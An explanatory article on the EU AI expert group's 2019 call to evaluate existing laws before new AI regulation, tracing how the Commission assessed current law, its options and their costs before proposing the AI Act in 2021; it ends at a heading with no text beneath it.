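# The EU expert group's 2019 call to check existing law before writing new AI rules

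## The expert group and how the EU evaluates its own laws

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was a panel of 52 experts who advised the European Commission on AI policy from June 2018 to July 2020. The Commission is the executive arm of the European Union (EU) and proposes its laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, then amend and adopt them. On 26 June 2019 the group published 33 *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (the 2019 Recommendations). In some of them, the group asked the EU to map and evaluate the laws that already applied to AI, and to consider new rules where those laws protected people too little. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law for AI in all sectors. To judge whether the evaluation came before this proposal, one has to know what the EU means by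 evaluating a law, which the Commission sets out in detailed written rules.

### The group and its mandate

The Commission set up the group to support the AI strategy it published in April 2018. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), the strategy had three pillars: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission, so her article is an insider's account and in places a defence of the group against its critics.

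The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (14 June 2018) reports that nearly 500 people applied for the 52 seats. The members were 30 men and 22 women, according to Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018). Industry had a large presence, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW, Bayer, Santander and Zalando. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, had a seat, as did other civil society groups and trade unions. The academics included computer scientists, engineers, lawyers and several philosophers. Daily Nous lists Luciano Floridi of Oxford and Mark Coeckelbergh of Vienna among the philosophers in *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society member that studies automated decision-making, left the group in October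 2018.

The Commission's register of expert groups, which EU Monitor reproduces in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists the group as "informal" and "temporary". The group was to draft ethics guidelines and make recommendations on the medium- and long-term challenges of AI. The Commission meant the recommendations to feed into policy development, a new digital strategy and "the legislative evaluation process". Advice on how to evaluate existing law was therefore well within the group's brief.

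The expert group's advice was not binding because, as Smuha points out, Commission expert groups have no power to make binding rules. The Commission was free to follow the advice in full, in part or not at all.

The group worked by consensus. Under its rules of procedure, members voted only if they could not agree, and a member who disagreed could decline to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did so for the group's first document, though its opening page carried a notice that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in it. The hardest argument, over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task a person can) among the risks, lasted until the final hour of the final meeting. Smuha adds that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most disputed points, so the disagreements were not simply between industry and everyone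 else. With 52 members, many sentences must have been compromises, so no single sentence can safely be read as the view of the whole group.

### What the group delivered

The group produced four documents, which the European Commission lists on its page about the group. The Ethics Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 and the 2019 Recommendations eleven weeks later. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. In July 2020 the group published its last two documents, a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI and a paper on how the recommendations might work in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

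In the Ethics Guidelines the group set out what it meant by "trustworthy AI". Such AI is lawful, it is ethical, and it is robust both technically and socially. From four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) the group derived seven requirements:

- Human oversight: people can supervise the system and step in when they need to.
- Robustness and safety: the system works reliably and can withstand attacks.
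- Privacy: personal data stay protected, and the data behind the system are of good quality.
- Transparency: people know they are dealing with AI and can find out how it reached a result.
- Fairness: the system does not discriminate, and people with disabilities can use it.
- Social and environmental wellbeing: developers consider the effects on society and on nature.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

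A list of practical questions followed, so that a company could check its own system against each requirement.

"Lawful" became a separate component only late in the drafting. The first version, from December 2018, put fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles under one heading. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and many complained that it blurred law and ethics. Some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. Smuha reports that the group had a small legal task force revise the text to remove that impression. The final version treats compliance with the law separately, and the group added that it did not intend the guidelines to replace current or future regulation. It kept its advice on the law itself, including whether to update old rules or adopt new ones, for the 2019 Recommendations.

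### The laws that already applied to AI in 2019

In 2019 the EU had no law specifically on AI, no legal definition of an AI system and no general scheme for sorting AI by risk. Many older laws still applied to AI because they covered anyone who processed personal data, hired staff or sold a product, whatever technology they used. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act contains the fullest official survey of these laws, and the table follows its account. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

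| Field | Main EU laws in 2019 | What the law could do about an AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); Law Enforcement Directive for the police and criminal justice | A person whose loan application a program rejected without human involvement could demand that a human review the decision |
| Equal treatment | Four directives of 2000 to 2006 on race, employment and sex | A woman whom recruitment software marked down for her sex could bring a discrimination claim against the employer |
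| Consumer protection | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) | Authorities could act against a trader who used an AI system to mislead customers |
| Product safety | General Product Safety Directive (2001); sectoral laws for machinery, toys, medical devices, radio equipment and vehicles | Authorities could keep a dangerous robot off the market |
| Product liability | Product Liability Directive (1985) | A person whom a defective product injured could claim compensation from the producer without proving fault |

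The GDPR had the widest reach of these, since it covers any AI system that processes personal data. The organisation that decides why and how the data is processed must process it fairly, transparently and for a stated purpose. Where the processing puts people's rights at high risk, the organisation must first assess the effect on those rights. Equality law was patchier, since each directive covers only certain grounds, such as ethnic origin, age or disability, and certain settings, such as work, education or the purchase of goods and services.

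The history of product safety law also bears on the dispute over "prescriptive" regulation. EU lawmakers at first wrote detailed technical requirements into the laws themselves, a fairly pure form of prescriptive regulation that they still use for food and transport. In 1985 they adopted what they called the New Approach, in which the law states the essential requirements a product must meet and standards bodies work out the technical detail. More than 20 sectors now use it, including toys and medical devices. The New Approach comes close to principle-based regulation, in which the law sets the aim and leaves the means open. By 2019 the EU had more than thirty years' experience of writing rules of this kind for products.

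### Evaluation, fitness check and impact assessment

"Better regulation" is the Commission's name for its method of preparing and reviewing law. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, traces it to the first impact assessments in 2002. The Commission made it a top priority in 2015 and revised the rules in 2017. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2017) was the version in force when the expert group wrote.

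An evaluation judges, on evidence, how one law or programme has performed. A fitness check, which the Commission introduced in 2010, is an evaluation of several related laws. It is especially useful for finding overlaps, gaps, contradictions and combined costs that a review of a single law would miss. An impact assessment examines possible future action. Officials define a problem, ask whether the EU should act at all, set out the options, including non-legislative ones, and compare their likely economic, social and environmental effects.

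For factory robots that learn from data, officials evaluating the Machinery Directive would ask whether it had kept the machines safe. In a fitness check, they might examine the directive together with the general safety and liability rules to see whether an injured worker was left unprotected. An impact assessment would come once the Commission was considering changing the rules.

Evaluations and fitness checks use the same five criteria:

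- Effectiveness: has the law met its objectives, and how much of the change is due to the law and not to something else?
- Efficiency: are the costs in proportion to the benefits, and who bears them?
- Relevance: do the law's objectives still match present needs? One of the standard questions here is how well the law has adapted to later technological or scientific advances.
- Coherence: do the parts of the law fit together, and does the law fit with other EU action? The Commission attaches special weight to this in fitness checks.
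- EU added value: what has EU action achieved that member states could not have achieved alone? Where there is little evidence of any, officials should consider repeal.

A fitness check always covers all five criteria, although people who say that old law should be "fit for purpose" for AI usually have relevance in mind. When officials evaluate a single law, they may exceptionally leave out one or two. Fitness checks also follow a set procedure. The Commission publishes a roadmap for comment, officials from several departments steer the work, the public has twelve weeks to respond to a consultation, and the results go into a published staff working document. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality controller, examines every fitness check. The Commission's guidelines distinguish an evaluation from a study by requiring evaluators to reach a judgement, so a list of the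 laws that apply to AI, however complete, would not count as a fitness check.

These rules would have made a fitness check of "AI law" awkward in 2019 for two reasons. The first is that the Commission recommends waiting until a law has produced at least three years of reasonably full data, and the GDPR had applied only since May 2018. An evaluation of the GDPR, the most important law in the table, could hardly have begun before 2021 on that advice. The older directives had been in force long enough, but presumably few of the accidents and complaints under them had involved AI.

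The other difficulty is that, under the 2017 guidelines, a fitness check covers a group of related measures, "normally" related by a common set of objectives. Data protection, equal treatment and machine safety laws have no such common objectives and are connected here by a technology that falls under all three. The word "normally" left room for such a check, and the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), published some months after the AI Act proposal, expressly allowed fitness checks on a single issue across many laws, though the example given is reporting obligations, not AI.

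The "evaluate first" principle connects these instruments. Evaluation should come before impact assessment wherever possible, so that whoever designs a new rule already knows how the old ones have worked. Officials may also do both in parallel, which the Commission calls "back-to-back". It is less clear how far the principle extends to a new kind of law. In 2017 the Commission wrote that any policy decision should take account of the lessons from past EU action, which would cover a first law on AI. In 2021 it wrote that the principle should apply whenever legislation "is revised", which on a narrow reading would exclude a law with no predecessor.

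The "evaluate first" principle is not a hard rule either. Both versions of the guidelines allow exceptions, for instance when there is a political imperative to move quickly, as long as the Commission publicly explains why. In the 2021 version, the Commission states that the guidelines are internal instructions to staff and create no legal commitment to outsiders. In *Evaluations and fitness checks*, BusinessEurope, an industry lobby with an interest in slower lawmaking, cites the Court of Auditors' finding that the Commission did not follow the principle in a quarter of cases.

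### Earlier calls to review the law for AI

The idea of checking existing law for AI predates the expert group's call. According to Smuha, the Commission had stressed the need to assess whether existing rules protected people adequately in both its April 2018 strategy and the Coordinated Plan on AI that it drew up with the member states that December. That year it also set up a separate expert group on liability and new technologies, whose tasks included assessing whether the Product Liability Directive needed revision. In the summer of 2019, Smuha wrote that the Commission was bringing forward a number of its periodic reviews of EU laws because of new technologies such as AI.

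On 12 February 2019 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and robotics by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'*. In the resolution, *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), members asked the Commission to re-evaluate current legislation regularly, in line with better regulation, and to seek changes where it proved unfit for AI. They welcomed the liability group but regretted that no legislative proposal had followed. They mentioned fitness checks in connection with intellectual property rules. They also urged caution about any comprehensive law on AI, arguing that the term covers so many products that sectoral rules were more likely to be meaningful to the industries concerned.

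Six days later, the member states' ministers also called for a review of relevant existing legislation, "where appropriate" and in line with better regulation, to make it fit for the opportunities and challenges of AI. The call appears in point 12 of the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019), which lists safety, privacy, liability and decisions taken without human interaction as issues to cover. In the same point, the ministers said that EU law should encourage the development and use of AI across borders, and they stressed the protection of fundamental rights. A reviewer judging whether a rule was fit for AI could have used the first aim to argue for loosening it and the second to argue for tightening it. Unlike the Parliament, the Council took no position in that point on whether a general AI law was a good idea. It also set no deadline for the review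 and did not say which laws the Commission should look at first.

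## What the group recommended in June 2019 and how it was received

The ministers had left open which laws the Commission should review first. Four months later the expert group answered this in the governance and regulation chapter of the 2019 Recommendations. That chapter is a fairly small part of the document. The summary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists eight chapters. Four cover areas where AI could do good (society at large, companies, the public sector and research), and four cover what this would take (data and infrastructure, skills, governance and regulation, and money). Most of the 33 recommendations have several parts, and ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group, puts the total at over 100 in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*.

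### From risk classes to enforcement

The governance chapter begins with risk. Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, highlights the proposal for "risk classes", which would let lawmakers match each rule to the danger. A program that suggests films would be subject to very different requirements from one that ranks patients for a transplant. For the riskiest uses, the group preferred a precautionary approach, under which authorities may restrict a technology because of a serious threat even if nobody has proved the harm.

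Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a briefing from the law firm Covington, gives the group's next recommendation as "evaluate and potentially revise EU laws, starting with the most relevant legal domains". The group wanted officials to systematically map and evaluate all EU laws particularly relevant to AI. For each law, they would ask how far AI affects its aims, whether existing monitoring and enforcement arrangements could still secure those aims, and whether the law promoted the principles and seven requirements of the Ethics Guidelines. The domains the group named were civil liability, criminal liability, consumer protection, data protection, non-discrimination, cybersecurity and competition.

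Equality law shows how the questions might work. The directives aim to stop employers from discriminating, but an employer may not know that its recruitment software marks women down. Enforcement depends largely on complaints, and an applicant who never learns that software sorted the applications has little basis for one. The directives would probably do badly against the transparency requirement in the Ethics Guidelines because they were not written with software in mind.

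According to Inside Privacy, the group was concerned that data protection law might be too rigid about access to public data for research. A university team that wants to train a diagnostic model on public hospital records, for example, may spend months establishing what the law permits. The group was also concerned that the law might protect people too little, because its duties of transparency and explanation do not cover non-personal data. If a city used a program to decide from anonymous traffic counts which districts get new bus routes, a resident whose district lost out would have no right under the GDPR to learn how the program reached its result. An evaluation of the law could therefore lead the EU to loosen the rules for researchers, extend the duty to explain, or do both.

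The group also asked policymakers to consider a new legal duty to carry out a Trustworthy AI assessment, including the effect on fundamental rights, for private-sector AI systems that could have a significant impact on human lives. The natural basis for the assessment was the list of questions in the Ethics Guidelines, which the group began to test with companies on the day it published the 2019 Recommendations. Companies could comment until 1 December, and the group planned to give the Commission a revised list in early 2020. A legal duty is harder to design than a voluntary list, because somebody has to decide which systems have a "significant" impact, who checks the answers and what happens to a company that answers badly.

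All of this was advice to "consider", but the group was firmer about a few uses of AI. It called for a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals, which Ní Cheallacháin reads as implicit disapproval of the system China was then testing. It also told governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance, and lawmakers to refrain from giving AI systems or robots legal personality. Even here, some sentences read like a committee's compromise. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group's warning that pervasive AI surveillance would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels".

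As a last step, the group wanted the EU to review whether the institutions that apply the law had the powers and capacity to protect people, and to harmonise rules so that trustworthy AI would have a single European market. It also proposed a permanent dialogue with the people whom AI affects to define "red lines" for applications that risk unacceptable harm. Hasselbalch (2019), in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, quotes this as recommendation 29.3 and notes that it refers to possible prohibition. The group drew few red lines in the document and left most to the dialogue.

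### The warnings against prescriptive and cumulative rules

The group also warned against too much regulation. The best-known passage, quoted in techUK's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), is that "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation should be avoided". The group reasoned that technology changes quickly, so principles are often preferable.

Suppose a 2019 law had required developers of recruitment software to run a particular statistical test on a particular kind of model. Within a few years, many developers would have moved to other models, and the test might have become useless. A law that required the software to treat men and women equally, and left developers to show how, would still apply. But a company has to guess what a principle requires until a regulator, a standards body or a court makes it concrete, and a small company can afford fewer lawyers to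 help.

Sileno (2020), in *Of Duels, Trials and Simplifying Systems*, gives a related reason why detailed rules for AI are hard to write. Lawmakers usually need some knowledge of the conduct they regulate. They know roughly what farmers will do, but computing keeps producing new uses whose effects are often unclear at the design stage. Sileno complains that the group nonetheless kept to a traditional division of labour, in which experts set the requirements and developers carry them out. The group did want people to reassess systems in use, but Sileno argues that in most organisations the staff who see a system go wrong have no power to change it, so only the most frequent or critical failures get attention. If so, broad principles will do little good unless somebody monitors how systems behave after release. The mapping would likewise need repeating as the technology changed.

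The group objected to "unnecessarily" prescriptive regulation and "often" preferred principles, so it left room for detailed rules where there was a reason for them. Ní Cheallacháin's summary omits "unnecessarily" and describes the group as warning against "prescriptive regulation" in general. A preference for principles is also compatible with binding law, as EU product law under the New Approach shows.

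A second warning concerned "cumulative regulatory interventions at the sectoral level". Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics and Ignoring Opportunity*, quotes it with approval and explains that such interventions could discourage innovation. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays already has to comply with data protection law and medical device law. If the authorities for health, insurance and employment each added their own AI rules, the combined burden might be too much for a small firm, even if each addition were reasonable.

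This worry can lead to opposite conclusions, either to write fewer new rules or to write a single horizontal law instead of many sectoral ones, as the Commission chose to do in 2021. BSA (2019), a software industry lobby, drew neither conclusion and welcomed the document as support for a "risk-based and sectoral approach" to future regulation. That reading also has some basis, since risk-based rules have to account for where people use a system. The document therefore gave the Commission little firm guidance on the choice between horizontal and sectoral law.

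### Whether the mapping had to come first

Some readers took the mapping to be a precondition for new law. Chivot praised the group for telling policymakers to examine existing law first "rather than issuing new regulation". FERMA, the federation of European risk managers, described a regulatory framework "starting with a mapping of EU laws".

The chapter gives this reading only limited support. Evaluating old laws and considering new ones are separate recommendations, and the group did not require the first to be completed before the second. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* presented the mapping as one part of risk-based governance. ALLAI's list of highlights puts it next to a risk-based approach to "new AI regulation", which suggests that new regulation was coming anyway. The clearest evidence against this reading is that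 the group called for a ban on mass scoring without first asking for a study of whether the GDPR or equality law already prohibited it.

The order the group proposed still makes sense as a way of working, because nobody can say whether people need more protection without knowing what protection they have. The Commission could have evaluated the old laws while preparing a new one and stayed within the advice, much as its own guidelines let officials run an evaluation and an impact assessment back-to-back. If it had left out the evaluation, it would have ignored a recommendation but not broken a condition.

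The group does not seem to have used the term "fitness check". Inside Privacy, techUK, ALLAI and Ní Cheallacháin all describe a request to map and evaluate existing law without mentioning a fitness check, and FERMA comes closest with the phrase "fit for purpose". The request resembles a fitness check in that the group wanted several laws evaluated, but its questions cover only some of the Commission's five criteria. They are mostly about relevance and effectiveness, and they do not address the cost of the laws or what EU action adds to national action. The question about the Ethics Guidelines falls outside the Commission's method, since none of the five criteria measures a law against a voluntary code written later. The Commission could therefore have done what the group asked without a formal fitness check, and such a check need not have answered the question about ethics.

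### How industry, campaigners and academics responded

Those who feared regulation liked the mapping and disliked the proposals for new duties. Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also thought the group had not been critical enough of existing law. Chivot argued that the group took the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, as its standard and never objectively assessed the harm they did to AI in Europe. The EU would struggle to compete, Chivot argued, unless it reformed the GDPR.

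This is only partly fair. Data protection was among the laws that the group wanted evaluated, and the doubt about rigid rules is in line with Chivot's view. But that doubt concerns access to data for research, a much narrower matter than the GDPR's burden on companies that build or use AI. Chivot also opposed a compulsory Trustworthy AI assessment, arguing that companies should design their own assessments and that those taking part should get some protection from liability. That would reward careful firms but would not affect a firm that chose not to assess a dangerous system, which is presumably why the group considered making assessment compulsory.

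The British technology trade association techUK also welcomed the mapping, but it accused the group of contradicting itself by warning against prescriptive regulation and then, later in the same document, calling for oversight mechanisms and new regulation. The two positions are easier to reconcile than techUK allows, because a binding duty to assess a system's effect on people can still leave the method to the company. The GDPR largely does this when it requires an assessment of high-risk data processing. Whether the Trustworthy AI assessment would have been prescriptive depends on details that the group did not settle. techUK's point about timing was stronger, because the trial of the assessment list had only just begun and it made sense to see the results before making any such assessment compulsory.

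techUK's other objection was that a mandatory assessment would duplicate existing law, since private companies already could not legally deploy AI that adversely affects a person's human rights. As a description of the law in 2019 this is too generous, given the gaps in the equality directives and the GDPR's restriction to personal data. In any case it is a claim about how well the existing laws work, and the mapping that techUK welcomed was the way to test it.

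A year later another trade association, DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which had a seat on the expert group, reported after the group's sectoral workshops that European citizens were in most cases "well protected from potential harm or discrimination". It concluded that the sectoral approach was right. Workshops can bring out what practitioners know, but they are weak evidence about gaps in protection, because people who do not know that a program has harmed them would not be there to describe it. An evaluation would have had to look for such cases in complaints, court records and the files of national authorities.

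The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose European policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was also a member of the group, objected to the document from the other side. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* argues that the overriding aim was to spread AI as widely and as fast as possible, to the detriment of precautions. Hidvegi wanted clarity on safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead. Access Now did welcome the proposed ban on mass scoring and the calls for tighter limits on biometrics and for criteria for red lines. The criticism fits the text fairly well. The group considered enforcement in its questions about existing laws and its review of institutions, but it mostly asked others to look into it, and a dialogue to define red lines would not forbid anything until it ended.

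Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of the Danish think tank DataEthics and also a member, defended the result. While working on the Ethics Guidelines, the group had renamed its "red lines" as "critical concerns", which critics saw as ethics-washing. Hasselbalch replied that the concerns had stayed in, apart from one about AI consciousness that moved to a footnote, and that all of them were now in the 2019 Recommendations with a few additions. Like Smuha, Hasselbalch also rejected the idea that industry and civil society were on opposite sides. Hasselbalch argued that subjects such as citizen scoring and autonomous weapons need research, policy and law, so the guidelines were a first step and regulatory reform was part of what had to follow.

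ALLAI made its case mainly through its choice of which recommendations to highlight. About half of the 15 it chose concern things that governments or companies should not do or should do less of, from mass scoring to lethal autonomous weapons. The list omits the warning against prescriptive regulation, which Chivot and techUK both quoted. Readers could take quite different messages from the same text, and techUK complained that many of the recommendations were so broad that they invited several interpretations.

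The most critical academic response came from Michael Veale, who teaches digital policy at University College London. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert*, Veale (2020) argues that the document has "significant deficits". He criticises how the group framed the problem and which people and expertise it represented, and says it failed to acknowledge the power and the infrastructure on which the modern information economy rests. MIT Technology Review, which reported Veale's disappointment with the Commission's next policy paper in 2020, called the group's report similarly lacklustre and said critics saw it as "heavily captured by industry".

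The charge of capture is hard to prove from the text, which contains a ban and a possible new duty that industry bodies opposed, but also much that they welcomed. The group said a little about power. It wanted competition authorities to consider a company's data advantages when they assess its market power, and it asked governments to counter commercial surveillance. In a passage that techUK quotes, the group also warned that Europe's lack of good cloud computing could put data and intellectual property at risk and stifle innovation. But that passage treats infrastructure as something Europe needs more of, while Veale is concerned with the power that comes from controlling it.

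That difference also matters for the mapping. A review of how AI affects each law will find rules that have fallen behind the technology. But it may overlook a company that tracks people across thousands of apps, because the company's power over them depends on the data it collects and the systems it owns, whether or not it uses anything officials would call AI.

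## What the Commission examined before proposing the AI Act, 2019 to 2021

On 16 July 2019, less than three weeks after the expert group published the 2019 Recommendations, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the Commission. She took office on 1 December, so officials had until early March 2020, less than eight months after her promise. They could hardly have evaluated seven fields of law in that time, given the procedure that even one fitness check must follow.

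The Commission missed the deadline. On 19 February 2020 it instead published a white paper, a document that sets out ideas for comment before any law is proposed. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The delay gave officials time for some of the mapping. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Act still presented the proposal as delivering on von der Leyen's commitment.

### The White Paper and the report on safety and liability

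In its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission saw a need to examine whether current law could deal with the risks of AI and be enforced, whether it needed adapting, or whether new law was necessary. This was close to the group's own question. The Commission provisionally answered that, besides possible adjustments to existing law, a new law specifically on AI "may be needed".

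Its reasons were mostly about enforcement and product safety. If an AI system is opaque, the person it affects and the authorities may both be unable to find out how it reached a decision, so a breach may go unproven even if the rule itself is sound. Product safety law covered software built into a finished product, such as a lift. It was unclear whether the law also covered software sold on its own, except in a few fields with explicit rules, such as medical devices. General safety law did not in principle apply to services.

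Safety law also dealt mainly with the risks present when a product goes on sale, but a program that learns in use or receives updates can become dangerous later. If another company adds AI to a product after the sale, it may be unclear who is responsible for its safety. Some dangers hardly fitted the old idea of safety. The Commission gave the example of a child's smart watch that does the wearer no direct harm but is so insecure that a stranger could use it to reach the child.

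The companion report on safety and liability, which the Commission published with the White Paper, was the closest it came to the legal mapping the group had asked for. The Commission concluded that safety law already protected people against all kinds of risk arising from a product's use, but that explicit provisions on new risks would make the law more certain. Such provisions might cover, for example, faulty training data or the mental strain of working beside a humanoid robot. The report also identified the general product safety, machinery and radio equipment directives for early review. The group's seven domains included civil liability but not product safety.

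The Commission gave the other domains much less attention. It listed the equality directives without assessing them one by one. On data protection, it wrote that there "might be a need to examine" whether AI posed risks beyond those the GDPR addressed, which implies that it had not yet done so.

### A self-driving car under the Product Liability Directive

The White Paper illustrates the liability problem with a self-driving car. Suppose the car's software mistakes a cyclist for a roadside object and the car hits her. The Product Liability Directive did not require her to prove fault, but she had to prove that she suffered damage, that the car was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

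Hospital records would prove the damage. The defect would be harder to prove. The directive treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, but no recognition software is right every time, so a single mistake would not be enough to prove a defect. The cyclist would need to show how often the system fails and what failure rate the public should have to accept, but the manufacturer holds the test results and driving logs. She would also have to prove that the mistake caused the collision, and the manufacturer might reply that no car could have stopped in time.

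The law was also uncertain. According to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, the directive did not expressly cover software and had no clear rules on updates. It was doubtful whether weak cybersecurity counted as a defect, which would matter if a hacker had caused the crash.

In practice, the cyclist could often claim from the car's compulsory insurance, and the insurer would face these difficulties instead of her. Someone hurt by a household robot would usually have no such insurer. So the gap was real, and the Commission had good evidence for it from its formal evaluation of the directive in 2018, before the group made its recommendation.

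However, the Commission left the burden of proof to a separate initiative on liability, planned for late 2021 or early 2022, and did not design the AI Act to close this gap. The Act would not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them under older, detailed technical rules. Lawmakers would only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they next updated those rules.

### The pilot and the sectoral workshops

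In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations tested the assessment list from the Ethics Guidelines. The European Commission reported as a key result that existing law already reflected a number of the requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This bears on the group's question of whether existing laws promoted the Ethics Guidelines, but it is weak legal evidence because the organisations were trying out a checklist on their own systems rather than analysing each sector's law, and the Commission did not say which sectors it meant.

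The group's last contribution, the sectoral considerations of July 2020, came out after the consultation on the White Paper had closed. In it, the group advised on how to apply the 2019 Recommendations in three sectors but did not evaluate the law.

Industry nevertheless treated it as an assessment of existing law. *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, first attributes the view that citizens are well protected to the group as a whole. Further down, the view is much weaker and belongs to the workshop participants, who considered existing law a good framework only in combination with the lessons of the voluntary Ethics Guidelines. Two of the three sectors, healthcare and manufacturing, also have strong product law. The workshops could have shown little about private recruitment or credit scoring.

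The group's sectoral considerations seem to have had little influence. The European Commission describes the group's work in its impact assessment and lists the Ethics Guidelines, the 2019 Recommendations and the final checklist, but not the sectoral considerations.

### Existing law in the impact assessment

The European Commission published its impact assessment with the proposal in April 2021. About five pages describe existing law and roughly eleven describe where it falls short. The strongest part concerns enforcement, which the group had also asked about. Laws on data protection, consumers and equality mostly take effect after harm has occurred. They place duties mainly on the organisation that uses a system and often leave out the company that built it, even though only that company may be able to fix a fault. No general rule required either of them to keep records from which an inspector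 could reconstruct a decision.

The evidence on fundamental rights consists largely of studies and individual cases. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score customers. A Dutch court found that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, was opaque and interfered unduly with private life. Sweden issued its first fine under the GDPR over the use of facial recognition in a school.

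In these cases AI was doing harm, but courts and regulators stopped it with existing laws. An evaluation would have tried to establish how often those laws worked and how often nobody noticed a breach. The Commission did not attempt this, and it conceded that the real scale of the risks to fundamental rights was difficult to quantify.

The impact assessment said briefly that the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive had recently been "evaluated as fit for purpose", citing a 2020 communication whose title mentions only the GDPR. That communication covered two years of application, a year less than the Commission's own guidelines recommend for an evaluation. The impact assessment then discussed what data protection law misses, such as harm from anonymous data. That discussion did not address the expert group's opposite concern that the rules might be too rigid for researchers.

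Officials sometimes concluded that existing law was enough. They left privacy out of the new requirements because the GDPR already dealt with it. They also rejected a compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights, similar to one the group had asked policymakers to consider, reasoning that users of high-risk systems would normally have to carry out a data protection assessment anyway. This second decision is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. The GDPR requires that assessment only where a system processes personal data, and the Commission had just explained that AI could violate rights without processing any.

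In its baseline, the future without an AI law, the Commission assumed that it would still revise the machinery and general product safety directives, and that new rules for online platforms would take effect. It predicted that violations and safety risks might nonetheless grow, and that member states would pass conflicting laws. Malta already had a voluntary certification scheme and Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal. The Commission also warned that public distrust could shrink the market. It pointed to June 2020, when IBM stopped selling facial recognition and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Those decisions show how fast a market can change, but they are little evidence of whether European law was failing.

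The Commission had also, in effect, put the White Paper's three-way question to the public in a consultation that drew 1,215 contributions. Among small and medium-sized companies, 16% thought current law sufficient, 37% saw gaps in it and 40% wanted new legislation. Among academic and research institutions, only 2% thought current law sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures describe opinion among interested parties and cannot replace a study of how the laws performed.

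### The options and their costs

The European Commission compared five options with the baseline. The costs are its estimates of the most that businesses would pay by 2025.

| Option | What the EU would do | Cost of meeting the rules | Cost of outside checks | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Let developers earn a label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion | None | Take-up uncertain, little legal certainty |
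| 2. Sectoral approach | Revise old laws or write new ones, use by use | No estimate | No estimate | Incomplete, with a risk of conflicting rules |
| 3. Horizontal law for high-risk AI | Set binding requirements for listed systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million | Effective and proportionate |
| 3+. The same with codes of conduct | Add voluntary codes for all other AI | As option 3, up to €3 billion if all other AI followed equally strict codes | Slightly above €100 million | Preferred |
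| 4. Horizontal law for all AI | Apply the same requirements to every system | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion | Disproportionate |

Option 2 was closest to what a reader like Chivot had hoped the mapping would produce, which was repairs to existing law where it failed. The Commission objected that it would leave some uses uncovered and that different laws might define AI differently. It would also be slow. The product rules alone would have meant reopening the 19 laws on the Commission's list, from toys to railways, and uses such as recruitment would have needed separate acts. These objections are reasonable. But the Commission said the costs of option 2 were impossible to estimate, while still assuming that the option would be cost-effective, so it did not compare the costs of options 2 and 3.

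The figures for option 3 draw on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside contractors prepared. The calculation assumes that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the rules on data, documentation and information would cost at most about €10,800 per system, but companies would do some of this work anyway, so the added cost is €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission put that at 4% to 5% of the development cost (it is closer to 4%) and applied the percentage to the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, about €65 billion. This gives a total of roughly €3 billion if the law covered all AI.

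The Commission got from there to €500 million or less by assuming that only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk. It admitted that it could not be precise, because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk systems. If the list had covered 30% of systems, the total would have been around €900 million. These totals leave out human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost the user of a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year where it was needed.

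### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

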